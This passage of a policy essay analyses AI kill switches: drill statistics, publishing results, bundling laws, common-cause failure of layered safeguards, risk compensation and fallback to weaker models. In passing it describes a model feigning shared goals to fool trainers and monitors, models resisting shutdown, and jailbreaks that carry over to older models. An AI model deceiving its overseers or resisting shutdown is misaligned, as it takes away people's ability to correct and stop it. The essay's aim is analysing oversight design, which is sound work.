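Regular drills reduce false assurance by showing people how well a switch works before they have to depend on it. In a September order, Governor Newsom asked experts whether California should require a kill switch that outsiders would keep checking, according to Asianet Newsable's *California Governor Gavin Newsom Moves To Push Independent Oversight* (2026). Repeated checks are better than a single test at launch because developers keep changing their models, servers and staff.

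A short run of successful drills is limited evidence that a kill switch is reliable. A switch that fails one time in ten has a 28% chance of passing 12 monthly drills in a row, and that chance falls below 5% only after 29 drills. A company that reports a perfect year should also say how many drills it held and how realistic they were.

American nuclear plants hold a full emergency exercise every two years, observed by federal inspectors, and test individual backup equipment much more often. If poor work has left one component defective, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission raises its estimate of the chance that the same problem has affected the component's backups. Similarly, if a software error made one data centre ignore a stop command, an AI regulator could assume that every centre running that software was unsafe until the company showed otherwise.

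Regulators could publish the results of safeguard tests, as the US Federal Reserve does when it tests whether large banks could each survive a hypothetical recession. Publishing results lets customers compare companies and makes it harder for a regulator to stop checking. If the drilling regulator had needed to publish proof that the Macondo well's blades could cut its pipe, someone might have noticed that the regulator had no such proof.

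Publishing everything about a shutdown drill would help attackers find weaknesses in the switch. A sensible compromise would be to publish only how long each stop took and what share of the running copies it reached, and give the regulator the rest. Under California's proposals, licensed testers would give officials their unredacted findings, according to UA.News. But the state's current law, as posted on Counsel Stack, exempts reports of critical safety incidents from public records requests. If legislators want the public to see drill results, they should say so in the new law.

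### Passing the switch with other rules

If one bill requires both a kill switch and audits, lawmakers can't pass the first and forget the second. But a broader bill gives opponents more to object to. When Governor Newsom vetoed California's SB 1047, he blocked both its shutdown requirement and its audits.

Whether to combine the rules depends on how much a separate vote on the kill switch would reduce the other rules' chances of passing. In the earlier example, a switch reduced expected damage by 10% and a testing law removed 40% of what was left. A combined bill with a 30% chance of passing would lower expected damage from 100 to about 86. If the two passed or failed independently, with an 80% chance for the switch and 20% for the testing law, expected damage would be about 85, slightly less than with the combined bill. But if voting separately cut the testing law's chance to 10%, expected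 damage would be about 88, and the combined bill would be better.

A legislature that can pass only a kill-switch requirement could give it an expiry date, perhaps three years away. Lawmakers would then have to return to the subject, and by then they would have drill results. But they might let the requirement lapse, as Congress did in 2004 with its ten-year ban on assault weapons. It would be safer to keep the requirement in force and let the regulator set its own testing standards if lawmakers haven't passed any by the deadline.

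### Why several layers can fail together

Relying on a kill switch is also less dangerous when it isn't the only protection. In a layered defence, harm occurs only if every safeguard fails. If a sandbox, a monitor and a kill switch each fail 10% of the time, and their failures are independent, all three fail together 0.1% of the time (0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1).

Now suppose that a tenth of each layer's failures share one cause, which disables all three layers at once. This happens 1% of the time. Each layer also fails for its own reasons about 9% of the time, and all three do so together about 0.07% of the time (0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09). The joint failure rate is therefore about 1.1%, more than ten times higher than before.

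Engineers call this a common-cause failure. Rausand and Lundteigen warn in *Common Cause Failures (CCFs)* that such failures can undo the benefit of backups. The calculation above uses one of the methods they cover, the beta-factor model, which divides failures into shared and separate ones. The table extends the calculation to other numbers of layers.

| Layers, each failing 10% of the time | Joint failure rate if failures are independent | Joint failure rate if a tenth share one cause |
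|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% |
| 2 | 1% | 1.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 1.1% |
| 5 | 0.001% | 1.0% |
| 10 | 0.00000001% | 1.0% |

When layers can fail from a shared cause, adding more after the third achieves almost nothing. Even ten layers are no better than one safeguard that fails 1% of the time. Halving the share of failures with a common cause would lower the failure rate of three layers to about 0.6%, lower than any number of extra layers could bring it.

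AI safety methods may fail for many of the same reasons. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) assesses seven ways of making a model safe against seven conditions that could defeat them. Three methods that need few resources and fit easily into current training were vulnerable to the same five conditions, one of which is that the model learns early in training to pretend it shares its developer's goals. Dung and Mai call their analysis exploratory, and it rests on their judgement of each method rather than on experiments.

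They left out monitoring and other controls applied after training, but consider them promising additions because these controls work so differently. Cutting the power would stop even a model that had fooled its trainers, but someone has to notice the danger first, and such a model may also fool its monitor.

A company can also accidentally create a shared cause of failure. OpenAI had several layers of safeguards on paper, but its decision to run the July hacking tests without its usual protections removed most of them at once.

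### Sagan's warning about backups

After the attacks of 11 September 2001, many experts wanted more guards at American nuclear sites. Sagan (2004), in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem*, warned that this could make the sites less secure. A new guard might be working for terrorists and help them defeat all the others. Guards might also become lazier if they expected their colleagues to catch any problem. And managers who felt safer might take on more dangerous work. Sagan calls this overcompensation, which is another name for risk compensation.

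All three could happen with layers of AI safeguards. The designer Don Norman gives a mechanical example of overcompensation in *With safety and security, more can be less* (2004). If a machine has a backup limit sensor, its operators may run it past the first limit, expecting the backup to catch any problem. He also describes NASA's Genesis spacecraft, which crashed, apparently because switches were installed upside down, although more than 100 people had reviewed it. A developer with four teams of auditors may therefore get less careful work from each one.

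In *How a System Backfires*, Ghaffarzadegan (2008) tested Sagan's argument in a computer simulation. The simulated managers hired guards until they thought their sites were safe enough, and started more risky projects when they felt secure. Overcompensation alone didn't leave the sites less secure than before, because managers cut back when they noticed security slipping. But it used up the spare protection, so the sites were more vulnerable when guards began working for the enemy. Weaker terrorists only delayed the trouble, because managers took on more risk in the meantime.

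The simulated sites did much better when the managers' ability to supervise guards grew with the number of guards. For AI, this suggests that a regulator should get more inspectors when developers add more safeguards.

The simulation can't show how often any of this happens, because Ghaffarzadegan had little real data and chose the equations himself. For example, he assumed that doubling the number of guards would make each one only 55% as effective, so the whole force became only 10% stronger. He also notes that Yellman, a critic of Sagan, thinks Sagan exaggerated the dangers of backups. But the simulation may understate the risk in AI development, because its managers saw security falling and had time to react, whereas an AI developer might get no warning before a large accident.

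Norman adds that conscientious workers disable safeguards that get in the way of their jobs. They prop open locked doors and write down passwords that are too hard to remember. Staff at an AI company might likewise disable a circuit breaker that kept stopping useful work.

### Falling back to a weaker model

People are more willing to use an emergency stop if it causes little disruption. A developer could temporarily switch its customers to a weaker, safer model instead of cutting them off. It would have to keep the weaker model ready on some of its servers, adapt customers' instructions to suit it, and practise the switch in advance. A hospital that uses AI to read scans might then get slower or less accurate readings for a few days, but it wouldn't lose the service.

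In the earlier example, a $20 billion shutdown to prevent $50 billion of damage was worthwhile only if the chance of escalation was above 40%. If switching to a weaker model kept most services going and cut the cost to $3 billion, officials could justify acting at any chance above 6%. Even if the weaker model had the same dangerous flaw one time in five, so that switching prevented only 80% of the expected damage, the threshold would rise to just 7.5%. A developer would then have less reason to hope that the government wouldn't dare to act.

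Anthropic's customers had an accidental version of this in June, when the government's order took the company's two newest models offline but its older models kept running. Switching to an older model would be harder for a company that relied on something only the newest model could do.

The weaker model also has to be safe from whatever went wrong with the stronger one. A trick that gets past one model's safeguards may also work on its predecessor, which would be another common-cause failure. Dung and Mai similarly suggest keeping other training methods in reserve. If models began to seriously resist shutdown, developers could switch to a method designed to prevent this.

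A fallback won't be enough for every emergency. Officials could begin by restricting one feature or slowing the chips, then move customers to the weaker model, and stop everything only if that failed. In a fast attack they would have to skip the early steps. Hospitals and banks might also hand more of their work to AI if there were a good fallback, so it could encourage risk in the same way as a kill switch.

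### What would settle the dispute

If a law made kill switches compulsory, researchers could measure how developers respond. They could record how long companies test each model, how often they run tests without monitors, and how much access they give their agents, before and after the law took effect. They would also need to track companies the law didn't cover. Suppose testing fell from 60 days to 45 at the covered companies and from 60 to 55 at the others. The law would then account for about 10 of the 15 lost days, if the two groups would otherwise have changed by the same amount.

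Comparing places would be harder, because a developer that sells the same model in California and France will probably have one switch and one testing routine for both. Researchers could instead compare companies that a law affects to different degrees, as Boomhower did in the Texas drilling study. AI companies that already have a well-tested switch should hardly change their behaviour, while those that have to build one should change the most.

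The table lists results that would help to settle whether a switch makes developers less careful.

| Possible effect | What researchers could measure | Result that favours the critics | Result that favours the defenders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moral hazard | Spending on precautions | It falls after the law passes and recovers when developers have to pay for more of the damage | It doesn't change with who pays |
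| Risk compensation | Deployments and agents' access after a switch passes its drills | They grow by enough to cancel the safety gain | They grow little, or no faster than at other companies |
| False assurance | What staff expect a drill to show, compared with the result | Staff expect too much, and become more careful after a failure | Staff predict the result well, or trusted the switch little to begin with |

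Counting accidents would be misleading because California's proposals would make companies report more kinds of incident. The number of reports would probably rise even if developers became safer. Researchers would also need permission to see the confidential reports.

Researchers should start collecting data before any new law takes effect. Asianet Newsable reports that California must publish its criteria for independent testers by 1 May 2027 and finish the main work on its register of AI auditors by 1 December 2027. If the legislature passes a shutdown requirement before researchers have recorded how companies behave without one, they will have no reliable baseline.

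Only a few companies build frontier models, so a comparison between them could detect only a large effect. Regulators could learn more by choosing the dates of drills at random. Researchers could then compare companies whose kill switch had just passed a drill with companies still waiting for theirs. Because chance decided which companies went first, the drill would be the likely cause if the first group repeatedly gave its agents more access soon after passing. The same comparison after failed drills would show whether failure makes developers more careful, and for how long.
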